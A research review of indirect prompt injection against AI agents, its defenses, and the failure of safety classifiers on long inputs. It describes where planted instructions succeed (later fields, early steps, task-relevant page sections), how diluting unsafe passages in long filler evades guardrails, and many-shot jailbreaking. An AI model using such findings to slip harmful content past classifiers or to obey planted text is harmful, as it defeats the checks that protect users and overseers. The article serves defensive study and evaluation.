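A tool response often has several parts, such as the sender, subject and body of an email, and an outsider can write in only some of them. For *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 28 simulated environments with 512 tools and tasks that took an average of 15.6 steps. They planted text in the last, second-last or a random writable field of a tool response. The attacks succeeded more often when the text was in a later field, which Mou and colleagues interpret as a bias toward the end of the response.

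But the fields probably differed in more than position. The last field of a record may be a free-text comment, where an instruction looks less odd than it would in a title. The researchers also used only one of their six styles of planted text for this test. Elsewhere in the study, GPT-5's success rate ranged from 1% to 59% across the six styles.

Planted text also succeeded more often in free-form responses than in JSON or YAML, which label each field. Mou and colleagues think the labels help the model identify where the data begins and ends.

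On a web page, it is even harder to separate position from content. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted text in four places on a copy of LinkedIn. The agent's task was to find out where a candidate was allowed to work. In half the tests, the user also told it to look in the "About" section of the candidate's profile. These are the combined success rates for three open-weight models:

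| Place of the planted text | User named the section | User named only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A random post in the feed | 1% | 4% |
| The candidate's post in the feed | 7% | 9% |
| The "About" section | 59% | 52% |
| The recommendations section | 20% | 29% |

Candidates normally put the information that the agent needed in the "About" section. The section's high success rate therefore probably reflects its relevance to the task more than its location on the page, and a different task could have made another section the most vulnerable. When the user named the section, the success rate rose there and fell in the other three places, which fits this explanation.

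### The step at which the agent meets the text

Mou and colleagues also varied when the agent encountered planted text. They placed it at the earliest point in the task where the agent would read text an outsider could have changed, at the second-earliest such point, or at a random one. Attacks consistently succeeded more often when the agent encountered the text earlier. This is compatible with the finding about later fields, because text can be in the last field of the first tool response.

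An early encounter could be more effective without any position bias, since it leaves more steps at which the agent might obey. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of obeying at each step after it reads the text. If it has n steps left, the chance that it obeys at least once is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If an agent has an independent 5% chance of obeying a planted instruction at each step, the chance that it obeys at least once is 46% with 12 steps left and 10% with two left. Mou and colleagues checked for success in the final state of the environment, so their figures combine this effect with any difference in how strongly the planted text influences the agent at each step. A tester could separate the two by counting how often the agent obeys in its next message after reading the instruction.

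*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses a similar measure. It defines the success rate at depth d as the share of 20 scenarios in which the agent follows the planted instruction after reading it in the output of its dth tool call. The agent can act at any later point in the trial, so instructions planted early again have more opportunities to succeed. With 20 scenarios, one changed outcome moves the rate by 5 percentage points.

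*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. On copies of an email and a messaging service, the planted text appeared either in the first screenshot or in a later one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable when the text appeared late and Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it appeared early, though both were highly vulnerable either way. Early could mean the first email in the inbox and late the last, so the comparison doesn't separate timing from position in the inbox.

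The user's task had a much larger effect than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 97% of cases when replying to emails, compared with 17% when only summarizing them. Cao and colleagues explain that sending a message fits naturally into replying, so the planted task seems like part of the user's task. If a test changes both the position of the text and the user's task, researchers could easily mistake this effect for an effect of position.

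### Detecting planted instructions

One defense is to screen each document before it enters the context. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, built a detector that looks for instructions of any kind, unlike a safety classifier, which looks for harmful content. They ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a small network on the last token's vector at a middle layer and on the changes to that layer's attention weights that would make the model more likely to answer "Sure". They needed only 200 training examples.

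The detector worked almost equally well wherever the instruction appeared. The table shows its accuracy on the kind of text it was trained on and on news articles with a different set of instructions.

| Place of the instruction | Familiar kind of text | News articles, unfamiliar instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 99.90% | 97.35% |
| Middle | 99.60% | 96.90% |
| End | 99.90% | 97.05% |

Accuracy was lowest for instructions in the middle, but each test set had 2,000 samples, so the largest gap in the table amounts to about nine documents. The figures for the middle are identical to the paper's headline results, which suggests that the headline results came from the hardest placement. Wen and colleagues had also removed very long articles to avoid cutting them off, so the small differences are weak evidence about an instruction in the middle of a 30,000-token contract.

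In a separate test, screening reduced the attacks' success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo from 33.6% to 0.12%. But the detector discards the whole document when it finds an instruction, and false alarms could be a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 documents contain planted text, and the 3.1% error rate on unfamiliar text applies equally to planted and clean documents. The detector would catch about 97 of the 100 but also discard about 3,100 harmless documents. It could also reject useful documents that contain instructions, such as manuals. Wen and colleagues argue that attackers would find the detector difficult to evade, but caution that their tests can't cover every attack.

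#### Intervening inside the model

A different approach changes the model's internal vectors while it runs. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tests this intervention at different positions in matched agent sessions with Qwen and Llama models. The intervention reduced the attack success rate by 50 to 56 percentage points when applied to the planted text or to the state just before the agent acts, but changed it by about one point when applied to a random token. The agents still completed about 95% of their legitimate tasks.

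Research on refusal found a similar pair of important positions, the harmful request and the tokens just before the reply. The second position is more practical for a defense because software can always locate the point where the agent is about to act, but would need a detector to find the planted text. The intervention had a weaker effect in another test, where it reduced attack success against Qwen 2.5 7B from 46% to 26%.

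### Repeating the user's task after the data

If a model favors the last instruction it reads, putting the user's task after the data should help. Li, Peng and colleagues tested this by moving the user's question from before the search results to after them. Most models became easier to defend, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did not. When the planted question came with text designed to compete with the user's question, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Vicuna-33B still lost much of their accuracy.

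Wen and colleagues report results for a related method that puts the outside text in an earlier turn of the conversation and the user's instruction in the current one. The method reduced the attack success rate from 33.6% to 22.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 24.1% to 14.7% for the small model Vicuna-7B. About two thirds of the successful attacks still worked. The method also adds a message boundary between the outside text and the instruction, so the improvement may not come from order alone.

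These measurements are from old models, and the defense may work differently on new ones. For example, repetition might help Qwen 3 more than gpt-oss because Qwen 3 gives more weight to later messages. In the closest recent evidence, repeating a user's harmful request before the final answer made models with tools somewhat more likely to refuse.

Repeating the task is also harder to arrange for an agent than for a chatbot. Each new tool result comes after the previous copy of the task, so the software would have to add another copy each time. A single reminder before the final answer comes too late if the agent has already made a tool call in obedience to a planted instruction.

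### Marking where data begins and ends

Developers can also put markers around outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. Li, Peng and colleagues used this defense in their main experiments, and the models were still vulnerable. When they compared results with and without the defense, it helped in some cases but not consistently.

Stronger marking doesn't reliably protect newer models either. The agents in *Hidden in Memory* had an "extreme" form of spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognize it as data. At the worst position, attempts to change the model's behavior still succeeded 61% of the time with Kimi-K2.6 and 8% with GPT-5.5. The markers leave the planted text readable, and Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh the role marker around it. This may be why marking fails, although their experiments didn't test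 spotlighting.

A general warning can work without any markers around the data. Day and colleagues added a rule against running scripts found in the project to a file that the coding agent loads at the start of every session. Over 1,000 sessions per condition, the attack success rate fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. The rule helped even though it came at the start of the context, well before the planted text. But they expect an attacker could get around it by rewording that text.

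Cao and colleagues had less success with a warning in the system prompt. It reduced attacks for some combinations of model and website, increased them for others and made no significant difference overall. The two tests differed in models, tasks and the wording of the warning, so it's unclear why only one of them worked.

Both teams also recommend limits outside the model, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent runs a command or changes a file. These limits apply wherever the planted text appears in the context window, because they don't depend on the model recognizing the text as planted.

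## Safety classifiers that read long text

Developers can also check a model's inputs and outputs with a safety classifier (or guardrail), a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe. If the classifier flags a request or a reply, the software can block it. Most of these classifiers are language models themselves, so long inputs can cause the same problems for them as for the models they protect.

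### What a classifier reads and outputs

A safety classifier's input can contain more than the text it classifies. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard reads a task description, a safety policy, a list of harm categories, the conversation and the required output format. It labels the user's latest message or the assistant's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and names the category of harm. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. A streaming version labels each token while the main model is still writing. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which looks for prompt injections and attempts to get around safety training, reads plain text and outputs only "benign" or "malicious".

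Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe texts that a classifier flags, and safe recall is the share of safe texts that it passes. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus safe recall.

Classifiers now have to judge long documents, tool results and the written reasoning of other models, but the texts used to test them are much shorter. Across the 17 public test sets that *LongGuard* draws on, average prompt length ranges from 8 to 182 words and average reply length from 60 to 272.

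Written reasoning seems especially hard for classifiers to judge. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on prompts, reasoning and final replies, and 14 of them did best on prompts and worst on reasoning. The classifiers were scored by F1, which combines unsafe recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 88 on prompts, 84 on replies and 76 on reasoning, even though its training data included reasoning. Reasoning differs from prompts in style as well as length, so length may not be the cause. The classifiers were also poor at quoting the passage that justified their verdict, so a human reviewer has to search a long text for it.

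### Unsafe recall in long text

*LongGuard* measured the effect of length directly. The researchers placed each of a set of short texts with known labels in Wikipedia text, at the start, the end or one of three depths in between. The resulting inputs were 256 to 32,768 words long. The study reports results for 15 classifiers, counting two Qwen3Guard models twice, once in each mode. The table gives the results for seven of them, in percent.

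| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84 | 81 | 69 | 81 | 80 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92 | 87 | 50 | 67 | 78 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 88 | 80 | 33 | 85 | 95 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83 | 70 | 32 | 89 | 95 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66 | 26 | 15 | 92 | 98 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86 | 14 | 0 | 84 | 57 |
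| ShieldGemma 9B | 41 | 7 | 0 | 96 | 100 |

Across all 15 classifiers, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points between the shortest and longest inputs. Average safe recall changed by only about one point, because increases for some classifiers offset decreases for others. It rose for 11 of them because they labeled more text of every kind as safe. ShieldGemma labeled everything safe from 16,000 words on. Safe recall fell for the other four, which often produced output in the wrong format. At the greatest length, 40% of WildGuard's outputs had this problem, and the researchers counted each one as an error.

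Six of the classifiers also lost unsafe recall when the filler wasn't English Wikipedia. From the shortest inputs to the longest, their average recall fell by 41 points with real chats as filler, 35 with program code and 33 with Chinese text.

### Start, middle and end

Position mattered more as the text got longer. In 256-word prompts, average unsafe recall was 7 points higher with the unsafe passage at the start or end than at the depths in between. At 16,000 words, the gap was 31 points. From 16,000 to 32,000 words, recall for passages at the very end dropped from 55% to 31%, so the end lost much of its advantage.

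In replies, recall was highest at every length for passages at the start. In long replies, it was about as low for a passage at the end as for one in the middle. The researchers suggest that classifiers look for instructions at both ends of a user's message but classify a reply mainly by its opening. If so, classifiers are likely to miss a reply that becomes harmful after a long harmless beginning.

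The average curve is a poor description of many individual classifiers. At 8,000 to 16,000 words, *LongGuard* identifies three groups:

- NemotronReasoning 4B, GuardReasoner 8B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B had a strong lost-in-the-middle effect, with gaps of 38 to 44 points.
- GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard held up well at all depths.
- WildGuard and ShieldGemma found almost nothing at any depth.

A classifier with no gap between positions may therefore be very good or useless, and a tester needs to report its recall as well.

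General-purpose models show a different pattern when they have to pick out individual sentences. In 2025, researchers gave Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models numbered lists of sentences, 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and asked which ones were hateful, offensive or toxic. To test position, they used lists of 1,500 tokens in which a quarter of the sentences were harmful. The models usually found the largest share of the harmful sentences when these were in the first third of the list and the smallest share when they were in the last third. Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the three datasets. The task may explain why detection didn't recover at the end of the list, since a model that lists its findings in order reaches the late sentences last.

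Recall fell as the lists got longer, and when the researchers added harmless sentences without changing the number of harmful ones. Recall rose with the share of harmful sentences, but a score that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless sentences peaked when about 25% were harmful, because the models flagged too many harmless sentences above that share. In long lists, the models often reported about the right number of harmful sentences but chose some of the wrong ones.

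All three models found explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse, even when they judged one sentence at a time. On one hate-speech dataset, Qwen 2.5 found 89% of explicit cases and 69% of implied ones. Much of the difficulty is unrelated to length, as with harmful aims that a model has to infer from a long text.

### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes a text longer and also dilutes the unsafe passage, which becomes a smaller share of the whole. To separate the two effects, *LongGuard* also tested inputs that repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the whole length. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average unsafe recall fell from 76% to 25% with filler, but only from 85% to 68% with repetition. The paper attributes most of the loss to dilution and the rest to length itself, for example because the input exceeds what the classifier can handle.

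Repetition also removes any effect of position, because it puts copies of the passage throughout the text. In the published figures for 32,768 words, recall averaged over prompts and replies was 17 points higher at the two edges than at the three middle depths. Recall at the edges was therefore roughly 35%, about 10 points (0.6 × 17) above the overall average. Recall for repeated passages was far higher, at 68%, so position can explain only a small part of the difference.

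Recall also rose with the unsafe passage's share of the text. The classifiers flagged 74% of prompts in which the passage made up at least half of the text, and 32% of those in which it made up less than 0.5%. For replies, the figures were 84% and 34%.

A single harmless document can change a classifier's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests, using a search system to find passages for them. Adding five passages changed an average of 10.9% of verdicts on the requests across five classifiers, and 72% of those changes went from correct to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24% of its verdicts changed.

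The number of passages mattered little. A single passage caused most of the instability, and most of the classifiers became only slightly less stable with up to ten. This suggests that dilution was not the main cause, since its effect should grow with each additional passage. The layout may explain the difference from *LongGuard*. She and colleagues combined the request and the documents using a standard template for search results, which can help a classifier tell them apart, whereas the unsafe passages in the Wikipedia text had no such label. The two studies also found different effects for related text. In *LongGuard*, filler on the same subject as the unsafe passage slightly raised recall for all but one of the 15 classifiers. She and colleagues found that related documents tended to destabilize classifiers more than random ones did, but the effect was small and varied by model.

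### From attention to verdict

*LongGuard* measured how dilution affects attention inside six classifiers. It looked at the last input token, where the model produces its verdict, and the share of that token's attention that went to the unsafe passage. On the longest inputs, this share was between a third and a fifth of what it was on the shortest. The text had grown 128-fold, so the classifiers were still focusing on the passage to some extent. When copies of the passage filled the input, attention to unsafe text did not fall.

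They then compared the scores the model gave to its two possible answers:

margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

The classifier answers "unsafe" when the margin is above zero. As the filler got longer, the average margin shrank in all six models, and in several of them the margins for many unsafe texts fell below zero. After controlling for length, the correlation across 48 combinations of model and length was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. The researchers describe these results as consistent with a causal chain but not proof of one.

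Experiments that hid part of the input provide stronger evidence. In inputs of 8,000 words or more, the six classifiers flagged 47.8% of unsafe texts. This rose to 70.2% when the researchers left only the unsafe passage visible, but fell to 24.0% when they left the same amount of random filler visible instead. Shortening the input therefore helped only if the unsafe passage remained. Because the classifiers answered "unsafe" in about a quarter of cases when nothing unsafe was visible, some of the 47.8% may also have been flagged by chance.

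The researchers also strengthened attention to the unsafe passage in the 5% of attention heads that most consistently picked out such passages. Multiplying it by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads did not help. Weak attention in these heads therefore causes some missed passages, but correcting it recovered less than a third as much recall as hiding the filler did. Similar heads already existed in the general-purpose models underlying the classifiers, and training for safety classification mostly strengthened them.

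### Averaging the evidence or taking the maximum

Probes are classifiers that work on the main model's internal vectors instead of the text, like the harm detectors from research on refusal. They take very little compute to run, and how much dilution affects them depends on their design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes and language models prompted as classifiers on requests for help with cyberattacks. In the long version of the test, the request came before, after or among code that brought the prompt close to a million tokens. The table gives error rates in percent.

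| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 14 | 99 | 0.5 |
| Probe, attention-weighted average | 10 | 88 | 0 |
| The same, trained on long prompts | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Probe, highest average in any ten-token window | 9 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Probe with 20 heads, highest token score per head | 10 | 0 | 82 |
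| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11 | 55 | 0.2 |

A probe that averages its scores over every token misses nearly all harmful requests in very long prompts, because a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt counts for only one part in 9,000 of the average. Taking the maximum token score avoids this because harmless text can't lower it. But each additional token is another chance for an accidentally high score, which explains why one probe that used the maximum raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts. Taking the highest average over short windows worked much better.

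Training on long prompts also solved the problem for the attention-weighted probe, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed no more attacks in long prompts than in short ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed over half of those in long prompts. Dilution is therefore a serious risk for classifiers, but not inevitable. Kramár and colleagues combined the results for the three placements of the request, so they don't show whether position mattered.

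### Checking text in pieces

The simplest remedy for dilution is to split the text and check each piece separately. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word piece. Llama Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The 30,000-token contract from the earlier example would need 59 segments.

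If software doesn't split a text that exceeds a classifier's input limit, the classifier may not process the end of it. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested a small general-purpose classifier that silently drops everything after 512 tokens. When the relevant text was in the dropped part, accuracy was 26.4%, about the same as guessing, and the model's stated confidence did not indicate the problem. Scanning the text in windows raised accuracy by 12 points over the default setting, but the model had to run 6 to 11 times per text.

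In *LongGuard*, the classifier first reads the whole text. If it doesn't flag the text, the software may split the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flag the whole text if the classifier flags any piece. The piece size depends on the text's length and whether the text is a prompt or a reply.

The researchers also tested attention-head sharpening, which doesn't split the text. It divides the attention scores in selected heads by a number τ below 1 before the softmax, which widens the gaps between them. With τ at 0.5, a token that had 20 times the attention weight of a filler token would have 20² = 400 times the weight. In the earlier dilution example, this would raise a 50-token passage's share of the attention in a 32,000-token input from 3% to 38%. Unlike splitting, which works with any classifier, sharpening requires access to the classifier's internals.

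These are averages for six classifiers on the main test:

| Method | F1 | False-alarm rate | Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text only | 65 | 17% | 1 |
| With splitting | 82 | 29% | 2.9 |
| With sharpening | 76 | 22% | 1.8 |

Splitting the input helped most when it was long, raising F1 from 40 to 79 at 32,768 words. Averaged over five test sets, the gain was 40 points for two Nemotron classifiers but less than 2 for Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard did not improve. Operators should therefore test whether splitting helps their own classifier.

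#### More pieces, more false alarms

The false-alarm rate is higher because one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole text. The risk accumulates over the pieces, as it does over the steps at which an agent might obey a planted instruction. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, a harmless text of 64 independent pieces has a 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47% chance of being flagged. To keep the rate for the whole text at 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one piece in 6,400. Pieces of the same document are not independent, since a medical article, for example, may cause several false alarms at once, so the actual rate for whole texts may be lower.

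*LongGuard* measured this increase when the software always split the text. With 256-word pieces, the classifiers wrongly flagged 14% of safe texts that fit in one piece, 39% of those that needed 64 pieces and 45% of those that needed 128. The rate for ordinary documents could be higher, because the researchers had removed every passage of the Wikipedia filler that any of several classifiers flagged.

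Splitting can also make a classifier miss harm that it would recognize in the whole text. As *Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out, the method assumes that at least one piece contains enough evidence by itself. Overlapping the pieces would help where a cut may fall in the middle of an unsafe passage, but not if the harmful aim becomes clear only from facts thousands of words apart. Reading the whole text first, as in *LongGuard*, covers such cases only if the classifier can still judge a text that long.

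## Whether safety training covers long and mixed contexts

Examples in a model's safety training can differ in length, in where the harmful part appears, in the role of the message that contains it, and in the kind of text around it. Even a coarse division into four lengths, three positions, three roles and four kinds of surrounding text gives 144 combinations. A short harmful request on its own falls under a different combination from a harmful request followed by a 30,000-token contract. If a developer trained the model only on short requests, its behavior with the contract depends on how well it generalizes.

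### How long the training examples are

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's training data in unusual detail. In the fine-tuning data meant to make the model helpful, examples averaged 846 tokens. Long-context examples, which covered question answering, summarization and reasoning about code, averaged about 38,000 tokens but made up only 0.11% of the examples and about 5% of the tokens. These statistics exclude the safety examples, so they don't show how many of those were long.

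Meta chose the share of long examples by experiment. Fine-tuning on short examples alone damaged the long-context abilities the model had gained earlier, and mixing in about 0.1% long examples gave the best results overall. In the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, Meta used only short contexts because this didn't reduce long-context performance. That stage also included safety examples, which were presumably short too. But Meta's result concerns ability on long inputs, which a model can keep while refusing harmful requests less reliably.

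A recent open recipe for safety training also relies on short examples. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 and Llama models on about 200 million tokens made from 185,000 prompts. That is roughly 1,100 tokens per prompt, including the model's reasoning, its answer and a separate explanatory document, so the prompts must be much shorter. The training reduced the success rate of harmful requests against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 25.4% to 4.9%. All nine safety tests used direct harmful requests or prompts written to get around safety training, so the result may not hold for long documents.

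This recipe may cover late positions by accident. To train efficiently, Zhao and colleagues joined examples end to end into fixed-length chunks, and in their formula the model predicts each token from everything before it in the chunk. A safety example can therefore follow a stretch of unrelated text. But its answer still comes soon after its prompt, so the model doesn't learn from these chunks to refuse a request made thousands of tokens earlier.

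Researchers also disagree about what counts as long. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) added 1,970 "long-context" prompts to its safety training for Qwen2.5-7B, none of them over 1,000 words. The prompts were mostly harmless questions about Wikipedia articles. The model's harmfulness score was 0.05 when trained with these prompts and 0.03 when trained without them, compared with 0.16 for the untrained model on the same test. The paper suggests that longer prompts made the training signal for harmfulness less stable. The difference is small, but it justifies checking whether adding long harmless text weakens what a model learns about harm.

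### Training on long safety examples

In *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a training set for long contexts. It is separate from Lu and colleagues' test, which is also called LongSafety. The set contains 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens, and each ends with a safe reply. Five of its eight tasks pair a harmless context with a risky question, two hide harmful material in a harmless context, and one uses a context that is harmful throughout.

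The researchers made most of the examples by adding text to existing safety data. In one task, 10 to 30 ordinary conversations come before a conversation that calls for a safe reply. In another, software extracts keywords from a risky question and adds the introductions of matching Wikipedia articles. For other tasks, the researchers inserted harmful statements into texts of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, at intervals of 5% of the text's length. The set therefore covers harmful statements at many depths, but the conversation task always puts the conversation that calls for a safe reply last.

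They fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with long contexts. The four options typically represented misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, noticing the harm but complying anyway, and responding safely. The share of safe choices rose in all six models, by 3 to 15 percentage points. It went from 51.4% to 66.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 43.2% to 50.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on ordinary long-document tasks generally held up or improved, so the models didn't become safer by losing their ability to use long text.

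The improvement partly extended beyond the training length of 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe choices was 15 points higher than before training, but Llama 3.1 8B's was only 1.4 points higher. According to the paper, every model improved on every type of context, but in its table Llama 3.2 3B fell from 52.5% to 43.5% when only part of the context was harmful.

The results provide little evidence about the effect of position. In the main test, the researchers shortened contexts of more than 32,000 tokens by cutting text from the middle, which would also remove any harmful statement placed there. They report scores by length and type of task, but not by depth.

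#### Do short examples transfer to long contexts?

Huang and colleagues also made a version of their data with the same questions and replies but without the long contexts. They mixed this version, the full version and two well-known short safety datasets each with equal amounts of LongAlign, a general training set for long inputs. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on their long-context test and on short prompts written to get around safety training.

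| Safety data, mixed with general long data | Llama 3.1 8B, long | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Qwen2.5-7B, long | Qwen2.5-7B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 43.2 | 5.9 | 51.4 | 7.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 12.3 | 52.3 | 10.7 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 2.9 | 50.8 | 7.8 |
| LongSafety without its long contexts | 50.4 | 13.8 | 59.1 | 14.7 |
| Full LongSafety | 54.5 | 33.7 | 63.7 | 35.7 |

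The researchers conclude that combining short safety data with general long data can't replace long safety data. But the version without long contexts achieved 64% of the full gain for Llama and 62% for Qwen, so most of the benefit didn't require long safety examples when the questions matched those in the test. The two standard datasets, which have different questions, helped much less.

The long contexts added another 4 to 5 points on the long test. That gap was similar in both models, but it could be partly due to chance, because there were only about 1,000 questions and one published result for each combination. On the short test, the full version scored about 20 points higher than the version without long contexts, so long safety examples may also improve short-context safety. The comparison can't isolate the effect of short data, because every mixture included general long data.

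### Contexts full of bad examples

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a model is more likely to comply with a harmful request after a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with such requests. Anthropic trained models to refuse these inputs, but the training only increased the number of examples the attack needed to succeed. Screening and modifying the input before the model read it worked better, reducing the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

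Anthropic found that the effect of additional examples follows a power law, as it does when models learn harmless tasks from examples in the context. This may explain why training only delayed the failure. If training lowers the whole curve without flattening it, a longer run of examples can still make the model comply. Flattening the curve could also make the model worse at learning from the examples users often give to show what they want.

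Three months later, Meta reported more success after fine-tuning Llama 3 on contexts that contained unsafe behavior followed by a safe reply. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this nearly eliminated the effect even with 256 unsafe examples in the prompt, and caused few or no extra refusals of harmless requests. But 256 was also the largest number Anthropic tested, and Meta's result doesn't rule out failure with more examples. Meta had no matching set of harmless requests for its main test of this effect, so the published comparison with other companies' models doesn't include false refusals for that test.

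Meta also tested whether questions about a long document containing potentially harmful information led to unsafe replies. The largest Llama 3 model was safer than two unnamed competitors. It refused fewer harmless requests than one of them but more than the other. Both tests were internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) combined fine-tuning with input cleaning. Each method helped on its own, and together they made the attack much less effective while preserving the model's ability to learn from harmless examples. Training on long runs of bad examples therefore seems useful, but there is only weak evidence that training alone can fully fix the problem.

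### When training teaches position instead of the rule

Training data that covers only a few layouts can also teach a model the wrong rule. If the operator's instruction always comes first, a model can get every training example right by obeying the earliest text, without learning anything about roles. It will then fail when the important instruction comes later.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found signs of such shortcuts in training meant to teach the instruction hierarchy. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on instruction-hierarchy data, then gave it system prompts with instructions to decline certain requests. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore that restriction, either in the user's message or in the system message itself. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the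 system message, compared with 100% and 74% before fine-tuning. It seemed to react to the sentence's wording rather than to who had written it.

To study the problem without familiar attack phrases, the researchers built a set of about 2,300 harmless training examples. Each had a task in the system message and a user message that the model could mistake for a new task. For example, the system message might tell the model to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user message might be "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. The researchers then tested the model on attempts to extract a password prompt or get past a password check.

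Llama 3 8B improved greatly on these tests, but it had partly learned to recognize kinds of tasks. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies barely changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected this problem but revealed another.

#### Closeness to the start

The retrained model relied on how close text was to the start of the input. Adding a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction lowered the model's accuracy on one test from 100% to below 50%. Adding the same sentences after the instruction had much less effect.

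The added sentences changed the system prompt's meaning as well as its layout, so the researchers ran two more tests to isolate the effect of position. In one, they inserted tokens with almost no meaning before the instruction. In the other, they changed only the position numbers that the model uses to encode token order. In both tests, as the instruction's distance from the start increased, the model gradually stopped treating it as privileged. The second test is especially strong evidence because the text stayed the same.

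Wang and colleagues suspect that models take this shortcut because pretraining makes them very good at marking the first tokens, possibly through the attention sink, while they have seen comparatively few chat templates. If so, a standing rule 1,000 tokens into a system prompt could lose influence even in a short conversation. This would fit the primacy effect that Laddha and colleagues found within system messages. But closeness to the start can't explain all of that study's results, since most Qwen models favored later messages over the operator's.

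#### A gap in the position numbers

The researchers' remedy was to leave a gap between the position numbers of the system and user messages. If the last system token has number k, the first user token normally has number k + 1. They changed it to

k + 1 + d

and kept the order within each message the same. They chose d = 512 for Llama and d = 256 for Gemma 2 9B when training on the original examples. With rotary position encoding, which both models use, the gap makes every user token seem at least d tokens farther from the system message.

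The table shows how often Llama 3 8B resisted four sets of attacks, in percent.

| Attack set | Before training | Original examples | Original examples with gap | With swapped examples, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4 | 33 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4 | 33 | 37 | 72 |

The gap helped on three of the four sets, and accuracy with ordinary passwords stayed at 96% to 97%, compared with 98% without it. But adding swapped examples helped more than the gap on two of the sets and at least as much on the other two. Broader data evidently helps a great deal, even though the model kept the position shortcut.

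To address that shortcut, the researchers trained on the swapped examples with a gap of 256 or 512, which made both Llama and Gemma more robust when extra sentences came before the instruction. Adding such sentences at random to the training data also helped. The researchers prefer the gap because a model given more data to fix one shortcut may still learn another.

These experiments used short prompts and did not test whether the gap works in long sessions. After 40,000 tokens, the model may have difficulty distinguishing a gap of 512 from ordinary distance. The method also separates only two roles, while an agent's tool results and user messages alternate throughout the session.

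### What OpenAI has disclosed and changed

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates its safeguards. The post doesn't identify a cause, which could be distance, dilution, imitation of earlier replies or a gradual change in what the user asks.

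OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. It then updated its default model on October 3. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that this update reduced unwanted replies by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations.

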